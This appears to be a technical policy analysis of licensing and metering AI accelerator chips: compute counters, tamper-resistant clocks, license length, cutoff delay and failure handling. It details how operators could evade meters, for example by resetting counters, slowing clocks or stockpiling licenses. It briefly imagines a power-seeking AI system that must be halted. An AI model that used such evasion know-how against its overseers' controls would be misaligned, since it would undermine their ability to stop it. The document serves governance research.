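Padding inflates the count as well. Chips divide large matrices into tiles of fixed size, fill any incomplete tiles with zeros, and multiply the zeros along with everything else. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns, Pedersen and colleagues found that padding added an average of 2–3% when the dimensions were multiples of 128 and around 5% otherwise. For matrices with dimensions below 512, which are rare in large training runs, it could add more than 50%.

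A simple counter records repeated and padded operations the same way as necessary ones, so a license for operations would have to deduct all of them from the developer's allowance. Developers would then have to weigh the memory they save by recalculating results against the extra operations they use.

Adding up the counts from all of an operator's chips gives the operator's total computation, but not how much went into a particular model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that each chip attach a signed receipt to its results, showing how much computation went into them. The next chip to use those results would add its own computation and pass on a new receipt, so the final model would have a total that an auditor could trace back to the start of training.

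Adding up receipts from different chips can count the same work twice. Suppose one chip does 100 operations and sends the result to two others, which each do 10 more. The receipts from those two chips each show 110 operations. If a fourth chip combined their results and added the receipts, it would start from 220, although the first three chips had done only 120 operations. The receipts therefore have to record where the work came from as well as how much there was.

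### Data traffic and energy

Memory traffic is the amount of data that a chip moves between its memory and its processing units. In training, this includes the model's parameters, intermediate results and batches of training data. Traffic doesn't rise in proportion to arithmetic. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns takes about 2*n*³ operations, but the two matrices and the result contain only 3*n*² numbers. Doubling *n* multiplies the arithmetic by eight and the minimum traffic by four, so a memory meter undercounts large multiplications relative to small ones. Recalculating intermediate results instead of storing and reading them increases the mismatch, because it adds arithmetic and reduces traffic.

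Traffic between chips is the best sign that they are working on the same job, which the other meters can't show. RAND's list links traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips, to distributed training and to running a finished model across several chips. It links traffic over PCIe, a more general connection inside a computer, to distributed training, loading training data and saving copies of a model. A meter for this traffic would count a busy chatbot service that split its model across chips, but miss a model trained on a single chip. It would also undercount a large training run whose chips exchanged data less often.

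Energy use rises when a chip is busy, and an operator can't easily falsify it without modifying the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions a prototype that uses detailed power measurements. But the energy for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, and Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power measurements alone constrain compute only weakly.

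Energy use is also a poor way to tell what the chips are doing. Ansari cites the training of the language model BLOOM, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation or a financial model could draw the same steady power. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training.

### Counters that the user cannot reset

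The H100 already has counters for arithmetic, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power. Programmers use such counters to find slow parts of their code by setting a counter to zero, running a section of the program and reading the result. If a license relied on the same counter, an operator could reset it and get the allowance back. Firmware also gives users access to the H100's counters. Ansari judges that adapting them would be the cheapest way to build a meter but the weakest against a hostile operator.

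A secure meter could count the same things, but only an approved event, such as a license renewal, could reset it. O'Gara and colleagues add that the chip must protect the reading on its way from the meter to the part that uses it. Otherwise, an operator could change the reading in transit without tampering with the meter.

The meter also has to keep its count when the power goes off. In Petrie's 2024 design it doesn't, so a reboot wipes out the rest of a license. A monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value without power, would solve this. The chip could keep one total of all the cycles it had ever received and another of all the cycles it had ever used, and work as long as the first was higher. Neither total would need to go down, so monotonic counters could store both, and the operator would keep any unused cycles after a restart.

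A cycle counter running at 1.7 GHz changes 1.7 billion times a second, which makes its count hard to save. Flash memory keeps data without power, but each write is relatively slow and wears the memory. If the flash could survive 100,000 writes to the same place, saving the count every second would wear it out in about 28 hours. If the count were saved every hour, the memory would last more than 11 years.

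As a compromise, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip keep the current count in fast memory that is erased when power is lost, and copy it to flash about once an hour. If the power failed, a capacitor, which stores a small electric charge, would keep the circuit running long enough to make a final copy. Without the capacitor, each power cut could erase up to an hour of recorded use, or 0.6% of the example license, and an operator could time the cuts to gain as much as possible. The chip could instead round the count up every time it started. This would protect the issuer, but honest operators would lose some allowance each time.

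The eFuses that Petrie would use to record spent licenses are harder to tamper with than flash, but they suit only counters that advance slowly. An ordinary binary counter resets some digits from 1 to 0 as it rises (from 01 to 10, for example), but a blown fuse can't be reset, so each step needs a new fuse. Counting five years of use by the hour would take about 43,800 fuses, far more than a chip is likely to have spare.

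### Clocks that keep the date

A cycle counter doesn't show the date, because the clock speed varies and the count stops when the power is off. Licenses with expiry dates therefore need a real-time clock. A date inside each signed license could set a lower limit on the current date, since a license signed on June 1 proves that June 1 has arrived. But an operator could hold back newer licenses, and the chip would have no way to measure the time since the last one.

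Real-time clocks drift as temperature and pressure change, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest correcting for both continuously. Small errors don't matter much for licensing, because a clock that runs slow by one part in 10,000 loses about 53 minutes a year. Deliberate interference is more serious, since halving the clock's speed would double the life of every license. An attacker might try to slow the clock by changing its environment or power supply. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of a related design, therefore proposes covering the real-time clock with tamper detection.

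The clock also has to keep running while the chip is on a shelf, in transit or restarting, which requires a battery inside the protected enclosure. If the battery died, the chip would no longer have the correct date, and a cautious design would block any license with an expiry date until the chip had a trusted time again.

### Checking one meter against another

An attacker who can falsify one reading may find it much harder to falsify several consistently. Petrie suggests comparing more than one meter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends independent sources of data, because two counters that depend on the same clock would still agree if that clock slowed down.

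If a chip's real-time clock shows that it has been on for 30 days but its cycle counter has recorded only 10¹⁵ cycles, the readings imply an average speed of 0.39 GHz. Either the chip was idle for most of the month with its clock turned down, or the counter missed some cycles. The energy meter could help show which, because an idle chip would have used little energy. Operation counts can be checked against cycle counts in a similar way. An H100 can do at most 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in FP16 during 10¹⁵ cycles, so a higher reading must be wrong.

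Petrie argues that a failed check must carry a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance. If the limits are too tight, honest operators could be penalized too. The speed of the H100 that Pedersen and colleagues tested varied by almost 30% during one steady task, so a check that required a constant speed would fail on a chip that was working normally. Even if a check wrongly failed only once in every 10,000 weeks of operation per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose ten allowances a week.

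### How accurate existing counters are

Since on-chip meters for governance have no working prototype, the available measurements come from ordinary performance counters, on machines whose operators wanted an accurate reading. In the largest set of tests, Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA estimated utilization from two of them:

**utilization ≈ share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)**

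If an H100's tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and its clock runs at 1.35 GHz out of a possible 1.83 GHz, its estimated throughput is 0.5 × 0.74 = 37% of peak, or about 365 trillion FLOP per second in FP16.

The researchers first tested the method on 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes, each repeated for five minutes, using H100 and GB200 chips and four number formats. They compared the estimates with the speed measured directly. The average error was between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points of peak, depending on the chip and format. Correcting for padding reduced it to between 0.06 and 1.2 points, but this required profiling each multiplication separately. The errors are larger as a share of the work done. For a chip running at 25% of peak, an error of two points is 8% of its FLOP.

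The method was less accurate on real training. This time the team compared the counters with the training software's count of operations, which is calculated from the model's structure, for 608 jobs run on 8 to 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025. Both methods gave an average utilization of about 25%, but on individual jobs they differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, and the correlation was only 0.53 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

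Some of the disagreement came from the software. In one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% of peak and the counters reported 26%. The software's calculation used sizes that were too large for parts of the model, and correcting them brought its figure down to 18%. Excluding the 82 jobs with errors of this kind raised the correlation to 0.78. The counters were closer to the software's figures on the largest jobs, which matter most for a compute cap. For jobs on 768 or more GPUs, the average difference was between 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points, depending on job size.

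The team also followed a training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs for 711 hours. The correlation was 0.72 from moment to moment, but 0.98 when the researchers averaged the readings over each of the run's 174 jobs. The second figure is more relevant to a license meter, because an accurate total matters more there than an accurate reading at every moment.

However, the tensor-core counter records that the circuits are busy but not which number format they are using, so utilization alone doesn't give a count of FLOP. On an H100, 25% of peak is 247 trillion FLOP per second in FP16 and 495 trillion in FP8. The 6,144-GPU run mixed three formats, and the researchers needed to know how much work it had done in each to calculate its peak. A FLOP meter would need that information from a source the operator couldn't alter.

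NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a tool for analyzing programs, can count tensor operations in each format separately. *Democratizing AI* reports a small experiment in which the tool's total matched the paper's formula for the operations in training a language model. But such profiling tools slow down the programs they measure, and Pedersen and colleagues consider them unsuitable for continuous monitoring.

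## How long each license should last

A shorter license lets the issuer stop a chip sooner after deciding to, but the operator has to renew it more often. O'Gara and colleagues leave the size of each license as an open research question, and published designs range from monthly renewal to nearly continuous permission.

### Cutoff delay

Suppose each license lets a chip run for a time *T*. The chip has *a* left of its current allowance, which can be anything from zero to *T*, and its operator has stored *k* unspent licenses. If the issuer stops granting licenses and the chip runs continuously, it will keep working for:

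**cutoff delay = a + kT**

A chip with weekly licenses, three days left on its meter and two licenses in storage could run for 3 + (2 × 7) = 17 days. If the licenses measure use instead of calendar time and the chip runs for only half of each day, the same supply would last 34 days.

A lawful operator who loses contact with the issuer depends on the same reserve. The chip stops after 17 days whether the issuer has refused to renew or a storm has cut the network. If every operator gets the same terms, the issuer can't stop smugglers sooner without also reducing how long lawful operators can run through an outage.

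License length does affect how far the cutoff delay can exceed the outage cover. A careful operator plans for an outage that begins just as a license runs out, when *a* is zero and only the stored licenses, *kT*, remain. A careful issuer plans for a chip that has just started a new license and can run for *(k + 1)T*. Suppose operators need to be sure of covering a seven-day outage. With weekly licenses they would store one, and the cutoff delay could reach 14 days. With daily licenses they would store seven, and the delay could reach eight days. With hourly licenses they would store 168, and the delay could reach seven days and one hour. Shorter licenses remove most of the excess, but the maximum delay cannot fall below the seven days of cover.

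### What a cluster could do after a cutoff

The importance of the delay depends on how much work the chips can do in that time. The table gives illustrative figures for the earlier example cluster of 100,000 chips, which does 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP every second at 40% utilization. The figures assume that every chip has just started a new license when the issuer stops granting them, and that the operator has no stored licenses.

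| License length | Compute possible after a cutoff | Renewals per day for the cluster | Licenses per chip over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.4 million | about 43,800 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 100,000 | about 1,830 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 14,300 | about 260 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 3,300 | about 60 |

Replacing daily licenses with hourly ones cuts the compute remaining after a cutoff by a factor of 24 but requires 24 times as many renewals. If the chips renew at different times, the average chip will be halfway through its license at the cutoff, which halves the amounts of compute in the table.

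With 30-day licenses, the cluster could start and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP after the issuer had decided to stop the cluster. With daily licenses, it could do at most 3.5% of that run, enough to finish only if the run was already in its last day.

An issuer could also set a license's length by dividing the amount of compute it is willing to risk by the speed of the cluster. To keep the remainder below 1% of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a license could last no more than 10²³ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes. For 1% of 10²⁶ FLOP, it could last almost seven hours. If the chips were ten times as fast, the licenses would have to be a tenth as long. A license for a fixed number of FLOP avoids this problem because a faster chip uses it up sooner, but the total would still grow with the number of chips.

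Licenses meant to deter theft and smuggling can last much longer. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI accelerators have a working life of around three years, so a thief who stole a chip with a new 30-day license would get less than 3% of its useful life, probably too little to make the theft worthwhile. Emergencies are harder. Petrie (2025) imagines a leading AI company discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that could make biological weapons. If such a system were already running, the issuer would care more about how many hours it could still act than about how many FLOP remained.

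### The work of renewing

The renewal numbers in the table assume one license per chip, but Petrie's 2025 design needs one for each security block. With 1,000 blocks per chip, renewing the example cluster daily would require 100 million signatures a day, or about 1,160 per second, and renewing it hourly would require almost 28,000 per second. In Petrie's own example, a million chips renew twice a day, or about 23,000 signatures per second.

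Nobody could review these renewal requests individually. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues for a way to halt dangerous training runs worldwide, would let an authority approve renewals automatically in normal conditions. The authority would refuse a renewal if, for example, the chip had moved to a prohibited country or had links to a banned organization. People would decide which operators and chips to approve, and software would sign the licenses until someone changed the decision.

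When license requests are approved automatically, a short license doesn't help until someone notices a problem. Suppose an operator secretly sends some chips abroad and keeps requesting licenses for them. If inspectors visit once a year, they will discover the loss after six months on average. Switching from 30-day to daily licenses would cut the time the smugglers could use the chips by at most 29 days out of about seven months.

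Shorter licenses would help more if each renewal required new evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making renewal depend on a chip's reports of its activity, its location or its compliance with other limits. If a chip had to prove its location to get each license, the issuer would find out about a move at the next renewal, without an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar arrangement in which a chip would lose some of its functions if it didn't receive confirmation, within an expected time, that signed records of its work had arrived. In both schemes, the interval between renewals limits how long an operator can withhold information, unless the operator has stored licenses.

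Frequent renewal has drawbacks even when it is automated. If one renewal in a million failed, the example cluster would have 2.4 failures a day with hourly licenses, but only one every 300 days with 30-day licenses. One stopped chip can interrupt a training job that spans the whole cluster, so operators would want to renew early enough to retry after a failure. Hourly licenses also keep the issuer's private key in constant use. An issuer that signed licenses once a month could keep the key offline the rest of the time.

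Some data centers have no outside connection, so someone would have to bring the licenses on a physical drive. If a courier comes once a week, every chip needs a reserve of at least a week. In Petrie's 2024 design, bringing seven daily licenses instead of one weekly license reduces the allowance lost to restarts. If restarts happen at random times, each one wastes an average of three and a half days of a weekly license but only half a day of a daily one. Daily licenses don't shorten the cutoff delay, since the operator has all seven from the start.

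### How storage limits the choice

If each license in Petrie's 2024 design uses up one eFuse bit, the shortest practical license is the chip's working life divided by its number of spare bits. A chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life could start a new license every 18 days. One round of 18-day licenses would let the example cluster do about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a cutoff, more than six times the European threshold. With ten spare bits, each license would have to last six months.

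Restarts use up the bits faster. If an operator restarted a chip once a month, the chip would use two 18-day licenses between restarts and run out of bits after 50 months instead of 60. Larger licenses help only up to a point. A chip that restarted every week would use at least one bit a week, so 100 bits would last less than two years however large the licenses were.

Petrie allows for about 2,000 bits in the 2025 security blocks that store a count of used licenses, which is enough for one license a day over five years, plus about 170 restarts. Blocks that use random nonces don't store a count, so memory doesn't limit how often they can renew licenses.

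Petrie chose monthly licenses for the blocks that work without cryptography, because every license reveals some of the stored secret. After 100 licenses, an attacker might know half of the secret bits, so a typical new license would contain 25 known bits and 25 to guess. If the chip made the attacker wait one second between guesses, trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations would take about a year.

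With daily renewal, the block would reach its hundredth license in a little over three months. It would need about 183,000 secret bits, instead of 10,000, to give the same protection for five years.

### What the designers have chosen

Petrie's 2024 paper doesn't explain why its sample license contains 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week of use. It lets the issuer decide how many licenses to grant each chip by weighing the burden on owners against the need to stop chips in an emergency. This makes *k* the main choice in the formula. If an issuer granted ten sample licenses at once, a cutoff would take about ten weeks to take effect.

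The 2025 paper uses three renewal rates: twice a day for blocks with random nonces, once a day for those that count licenses, and once a month for those without cryptography. Petrie also recommends that licenses last long enough, "e.g., days," for communication to resume after a network failure. He suggests satellite links or physically delivered storage devices as backups.

A chip can renew its license twice a day and still hold several days of allowance if it can top up before the allowance runs out. If the meter holds at most three days of allowance and the operator refills it every 12 hours, the chip would always have between two and a half and three days left. The issuer could refuse any of these refills, but the chip could keep running for up to three days after a refusal.

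Petrie proposes including several types of block on the same chip, in case an attacker defeats one of them. If some blocks renewed daily and others monthly, an intact chip would become useless within about a day after renewals stopped. The monthly blocks would matter only if someone had disabled the daily ones, and the chip could then keep working for up to a month.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes almost continuous permission, which would need much smaller increments. The issuer could measure them in time, FLOP or possibly tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes), and could turn off a model by withholding the next increment. Aguirre doesn't say how small they should be. With one-second licenses and none in reserve, the example cluster could do only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after a cutoff. But the issuer would have to sign 100,000 licenses every second, and a network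 failure of a few seconds would stop the whole cluster.

Aguirre and Petrie have partly different goals. Aguirre wants to be able to switch off a particular model while it runs, so a delay of even seconds may matter. Petrie's 2024 design is meant to enforce export controls while being "unobtrusive" to approved owners, and a week's delay does little harm to that goal.

### Stockpiling

Short licenses provide little control if operators can save them. Suppose an issuer sends every chip a weekly license for a week's worth of clock cycles, and an operator runs the chips half the time. If the meter stops while a chip is idle, the operator will have 26 spare licenses per chip after a year. The example cluster could then run for six months after a cutoff and do about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 26 times the figure in the table for weekly licenses. The operator might build up this reserve unintentionally, because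 business was slow.

An expiry date limits the reserve directly if the chip has a trustworthy clock. O'Gara and colleagues describe licenses that a chip can't activate after a certain date. An operator could still activate one on its last valid day and use all of it, so if weekly licenses must start within 14 days of issue, the cutoff delay could be 21 days. If the license also stops working at its expiry date, even with allowance left, the maximum delay is 14 days.

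*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, gives each license a compute budget and an expiry date, and the device halts when it reaches either one. A license might contain enough FLOP for one day of heavy use but remain valid for three days, so a lightly used chip wouldn't need to renew as often. If renewals were cut off, a busy chip would stop within a day and an idle one within three. The hardware would also cap the budget of each license, which would limit the damage from one mistaken license, though someone with a stolen signing key could still issue many licenses below the cap.

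If licenses expire, honest operators lose allowance whenever their chips sit idle. They also can't prepare for an outage that lasts longer than the licenses are valid.

Petrie suggests a remedy that needs no clock. Before granting more licenses, the issuer could ask for an attestation that the chip had used its earlier ones. Because a chip in the 2024 design must use its licenses in order, the attestation would need to contain only the ID of the last license used. If the issuer has granted licenses 1 to 40 and the chip last used number 31, the operator can have at most nine left. If the issuer waited until the stock fell to two before granting another, the cutoff delay would never exceed the duration of four licenses: the one in use, the two in storage and the new one.

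An operator would gain nothing by sending an old attestation, because it would show a lower number and make the stock look larger. To make the stock look smaller, the operator would have to forge a higher number by extracting the chip's private key or tampering with the chip. Petrie gives this kind of attestation only medium importance, below secure firmware and protected memory. That seems too low for an issuer that wants a predictable cutoff, because without attestations or expiry dates, a lawful operator's stock could grow for years.

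The issuer could also limit how far ahead it grants licenses, but to do this it needs to know how much the chips have used. A limit based only on the calendar doesn't work, as the example of the half-idle cluster shows. The issuer in that example never granted more than one week at a time.

Operators can't stockpile licenses tied to a nonce in storage in the same way. But the security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design add each new license to their remaining allowance, so an operator could build up a reserve in the meter by requesting one license after another. To prevent this, the issuer could refuse requests that came too often, or the block could reject any license that would raise its allowance above a fixed maximum. A restart would also erase the reserve.

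### Different lengths for different customers

An issuer can give different applicants different terms. In Petrie's 2024 design, the license specifies the number of cycles, so the issuer can change that number without changing the chip. The issuer could ask applicants about the owner, the location and the purpose of the work, and use the answers to set the length.

CNAS recommends that the US Commerce Department vary its export licenses by destination and by the chip's security features. It also suggests introducing operating licenses first on chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling. The length of a chip's license could vary for the same reasons. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 chips in the example are in high-risk places and renew daily, while the other 90,000 renew every 30 days, requiring 13,000 renewals a day in total. With the same number of renewals spread evenly, every chip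 would have a 7.7-day license, including those in high-risk places.

This approach works better against smuggling than in an emergency. The most trusted customers are likely to include the companies with the largest clusters. Those companies are also the most likely to train a model with unexpected and dangerous abilities. In the example, the 90,000 trusted chips could do up to 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a cutoff. An issuer worried about both problems might give long licenses only to trusted customers with small clusters.

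An issuer could also vary the license length over time, using longer licenses before planned network maintenance and shorter ones during a crisis. A longer license helps as soon as the chip receives it, but a shorter one has no effect until the chip has used up its old reserve. An issuer that switched from 30-day to daily licenses could wait a month for the change to take effect, so it would have to switch before the crisis began.

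Variable terms also give the issuer more power over individual companies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* contrasts licenses, which depend on an authority's discretion, with rules that apply equally to every chip. Even without refusing a company a license, an issuer could pressure it by making its licenses so short that any network problem would stop its business. Publishing the criteria for each license length would make such pressure harder to hide.

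The same paper describes licenses that cover only certain activities, such as very large training runs. A developer would get one after passing an audit, and the authority could revoke it by declining to renew it. These licenses could be shorter than those that control all use of the chip, because the chip could still do other work after a missed renewal. But the chip would need a reliable way to recognize a very large run.

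### Limits on rate and on lifetime use

Regular renewal limits how much a chip can compute in a given period, but not over its lifetime. If a chip receives a license for 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each day, it can average 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that rate it will have done 6.3 × 10²² FLOP after five years, and it can continue for as long as the issuer keeps renewing. Saved licenses would let it exceed the average for a while, up to its peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

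A lifetime cap needs a counter that never resets. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could record all the operations it has ever done and shut down when the total passes a threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar limit but warn that a developer could get around it by splitting a large run into smaller parts that each stay below the cap.

If every chip had a lifetime cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, one chip in the example would take almost 800 years to reach it, but the cluster could train a 10²⁵ FLOP model every three days. To stop the cluster at 10²⁵ FLOP, each chip's cap would have to be 10²⁰ FLOP. Every chip would then stop working permanently after about three days of use, even if it had run only small jobs. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adding limits on cluster size or a central license server that could track use across many chips.

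Aguirre would cap both total computation and rate, but for AI models instead of chips. He suggests starting at 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the speed at which the model runs. The example cluster has a combined peak rate of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so an issuer could enforce the rate cap by licensing no more than 100,000 such chips to one operator at a time, as long as the licenses expired and the operator couldn't save them for use on a larger set of chips.

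The total is harder to enforce with licenses. At 40% utilization, the cluster would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 289 days. If the issuer stopped granting licenses then, it could be sure that no model trained on the cluster had exceeded the cap. But it would also shut down an operator that had spent those 289 days training hundreds of unrelated models, each far below the cap.

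## What happens when a renewal does not arrive

A chip that runs out of allowance responds the same way whether the issuer has refused to license a smuggler or a lawful operator has lost its network connection. Petrie's designs are fail-secure, meaning a fault or a missing renewal leaves the chip disabled. This gives the issuer more control but reduces availability, the share of time an authorized operator can use the chips.

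### Halting, slowing or waiting

O'Gara and colleagues say a chip without a valid license could shut down or run at reduced capacity, and the restriction could cover every function or only one, such as memory transfers. A designer could also add a grace period. The table compares how four responses would affect a lawful operator whose renewals have failed and a smuggler with 10,000 unlicensed chips. The 10% speed and the seven days in the table are examples.

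| Response at zero allowance | What the lawful operator loses | What the smuggler keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | All computing until a license arrives | Nothing |
| Slowdown to 10% of normal speed | At least 90% of the chips' work | The equivalent of 1,000 chips, indefinitely |
| No fast links between chips | Jobs that need many chips | Full speed on every chip, for jobs that fit on one |
| Seven days of grace, then a full halt | Nothing, if a license arrives within the week | Full use for one more week |

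Even a full halt has to leave part of the chip running, or the operator could never load a new license. Petrie's 2025 design needs working logic to send out nonces and deliver the replies to the security blocks. If a few blocks missed their renewal while the others continued, the chip might produce wrong results instead of stopping, and such errors are hard to trace. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. If a chip halted fully and reported an error as soon as any block's license ran out, its operator would avoid that search.

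Slowing a chip disrupts a large training job almost as much as stopping it. The other chips have to wait for the slowest one, so a single chip at 10% speed can hold back the whole cluster. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, calls such faults "gray failures" and describes them as harder to detect than complete stops. However, a smuggler who runs many small jobs on chips at 10% speed keeps a tenth of the computing power. At that speed, the example cluster of 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 290 days instead of 29. If the issuer cut the speed to 1%, the run would take almost eight years.

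Disabling the fast links between chips would stop large training runs but not smaller jobs. It would do little to stop a smuggler from running trained models that each fit on one chip.

A grace period delays the cutoff just as a longer license would. If a chip with a weekly license gets a week of grace, the issuer has in effect granted two weeks. The grace period warns the operator that something has gone wrong, but the chip could give the same warning two days before the license expired. The chip would also need to record in protected memory that it had used its grace period, or an unlicensed operator could get another by restarting the chip.

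### Why one missed renewal can stop a cluster

Suppose each of 100,000 chips independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to renew. The chance that at least one fails is:

**1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%**

With daily licenses, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about one failed renewal every ten days. In a synchronized training job, the affected chip can stop all the others.

Petrie's security blocks could make failures much more common. With 1,000 blocks per chip, each round involves 100 million renewals, so a one-in-a-million failure rate would produce about 100 failures per round. To bring the chance of at least one failure per round back to 9.5%, no more than one renewal in a billion could fail. The blocks on a chip would probably share a connection and often fail together, so fewer chips would be affected. But the redundancy still favors the issuer over the operator, because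 an attacker has to disable most of the blocks, while a lawful operator needs practically all of them to work.

Large clusters already suffer frequent interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Recovery takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave as little as 8 minutes out of every 18, or 44% of the time, for training. *MCCL* cites an estimate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first link failure in under half an hour.

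Smaller clusters lose far less time. The 32,000-GPU job spent 95–97% of its time training, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. *MoFa* (2025) recounts an older case, in which Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

One missed renewal every ten days would add little to 80 interruptions a day. Hourly licenses, with 2.4 expected failures a day, would add only 3%. One daily renewal in 1,250 would have to fail for licensing to double the number of interruptions.

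The 18-minute estimate may be too pessimistic. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, the same rate would give a 100,000-GPU cluster about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Daily renewals would then add about 0.3% and hourly renewals about 8%.

Isolated failures are therefore a fairly weak objection to licensing. A fault that stops many chips at once is more serious, and firmware can cause one. In the 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug put storage drives into read-only mode and accounted for a growing number of drive failures. Petrie acknowledges that flawed security blocks could stop legitimate use, but says chipmakers can reduce the risk with methods they already use for other circuits. A manufacturer could fix a fault in a firmware license check with an update, but couldn't repair a faulty circuit in chips it had already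 sold.

### Early renewal, spare chips and checkpoints

If a chip requests its next license early, it has time to retry after a failure. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing and the attempts are independent, two in a row fail once in a million times and three in a row once in a billion. With three attempts per chip, at least one chip in the cluster would fail to renew in only 0.01% of rounds. The attempts have to be far enough apart for the problem to clear, since three tries in one minute would all fail during a ten-minute outage.

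If 100,000 weekly renewals are staggered evenly, the issuer handles one about every six seconds instead of all of them at once. With staggering, a faulty batch of licenses would also affect only a few chips before someone noticed.

Staggering license expirations without early renewal gives a synchronized job almost no protection against an outage, because the job can run only until the first chip's license runs out. If the licenses expire evenly through the week and the operator has none in storage, the first chip will stop about six seconds after the issuer's server fails. If every chip instead gets its next license when half of the current one remains, the job can keep running through an outage of three and a half days.

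Even successful renewals could slow a staggered cluster. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip halts when its meter reaches zero and then looks for the next license. Petrie doesn't say how long this takes. Salpekar and colleagues report that a normal training step takes about 20 seconds, so with a changeover every six seconds, almost every step would include at least one. If each changeover took a second, the job would lose at least about 5% of its time. The chip could avoid the pause by checking the next license before the current one ran out.

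Spare chips shorten the recovery when a renewal fails. Salpekar and colleagues found that returning all the GPUs to Meta's private cloud and requesting a new set could take up to five minutes, so they kept a few GPUs on standby. But a spare chip would need a license before the failure. In Petrie's 2024 design, the spare could be switched off with its licenses in storage. A chip with security blocks has no allowance while switched off, so the operator would have to keep it powered and renewed. Spares also don't help if the issuer is down, because their licenses run out too.

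After operators replace a broken chip, they usually restart the training job from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. If the job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, they lose an average of 15 minutes of work per interruption, plus the recovery time. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that operators don't save more often because checkpoints are very large and the storage network can be too slow. A missed renewal is easier to prepare for than a broken chip, because the meter shows when the allowance will run out. The training software could save a checkpoint shortly beforehand, so the operator would lose only the recovery time.

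A cluster can also limit how far a failure spreads. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. On 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. With the same arrangement, a GPU that missed its renewal would interrupt only its own group. The evidence that this arrangement doesn't harm the finished model is weaker, since the team extrapolated from tests on 256 GPUs.

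### What a power cut erases

In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power also loses its unused allowance. An operator with stored licenses can start the next one as soon as power returns, but a chip with security blocks has to wait for the issuer. The allowance in its security blocks therefore protects against a network failure but not against a storm that cuts both the network and the power.

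Routine restarts would waste little of the allowance. Host maintenance, operating-system faults and reboots caused 119 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted, or about 18%. At 80 interruptions a day, about 14 would be routine restarts. If each one reset a server with eight chips on weekly licenses, the operator would lose an average of 3.5 days of allowance per chip, or 14 × 8 × 3.5 = 392 chip-days a day. That is about 0.4% of the 100,000 chip-days the cluster uses each day.

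A power cut to the whole cluster would erase about 350,000 chip-days of allowance, enough to run the cluster for three and a half days. The issuer could replace the lost allowance, but it would need evidence of the power cut, because an operator could invent one to get extra licenses. An attestation that lists only the last license used wouldn't help, since it doesn't show how much of that license the chip had spent.

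A chip could avoid these losses by saving its balance in secure memory or in counters that can't go backward. If the balance were in ordinary memory, an operator could restore an old one as easily as an old license record. Without secure storage, the fail-secure choice is to discard the balance.

### When the issuer fails

An issuer can also be too busy to answer. After an outage, it has to deal with the requests that have built up as well as the new ones. If chips normally need *r* licenses an hour, the issuer can sign *s* an hour, and the outage lasts *D* hours, then:

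**time to clear the backlog = rD ÷ (s − r)**

An issuer with 25% more capacity than it normally needs would take 24 hours to recover from a six-hour outage. Some chips might use up their allowance while they waited, so the issuer should first serve those with the least left.

Restarting a cluster after a power cut is harder. With 1,000 security blocks per chip, the example cluster would need 100 million licenses at once, as many as it normally uses in a day with daily renewal. To supply them in 10 minutes, the issuer would have to sign about 167,000 per second.

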